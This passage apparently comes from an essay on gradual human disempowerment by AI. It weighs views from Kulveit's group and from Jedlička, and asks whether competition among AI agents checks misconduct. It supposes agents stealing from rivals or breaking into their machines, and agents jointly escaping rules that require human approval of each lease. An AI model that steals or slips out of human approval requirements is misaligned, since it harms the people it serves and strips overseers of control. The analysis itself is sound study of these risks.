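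The disagreement is partly about how well people could coordinate to stop this. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argues that even if everyone had a faithful AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective problems. For instance, several small states in an arms race might send brilliant AI diplomats who find new ways to threaten one another. The co-author is uncertain, and thinks the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

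Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union better placed to cushion job losses and China's government keeping tighter control of AI.

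These are good reasons to doubt a smooth worldwide slide. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Divergence between countries would protect people only if the more cautious countries could sustain slower growth than their rivals.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful decline in humanity's share is much less troubling to anyone who thinks AI agents deserve a say in the future, as human children do. This view depends on which AI agents have moral standing, but the economic argument applies whether or not any do.

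### Rivalry as a check on each agent

Competition among AI agents still benefits people by lowering prices and fees and giving customers an alternative when an agent serves them badly. When an agent steals from others, its victims have a reason to expose it, and rivals of similar ability are more likely than people to notice the theft. Having several strong agents also makes it harder for any one to dominate the rest.

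These checks are strongest where an agent's misconduct hurts its competitors, and weak where all the agents, or all their owners, gain at other people's expense. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies building AI already have an incentive to push against some regulation, and even fierce rivals can share that goal. If one vending agent broke into another's machines, the other would have good reason to report it. But if the town stopped requiring a person to approve each lease, every agent would avoid the same delay, and none would have a commercial reason to object.
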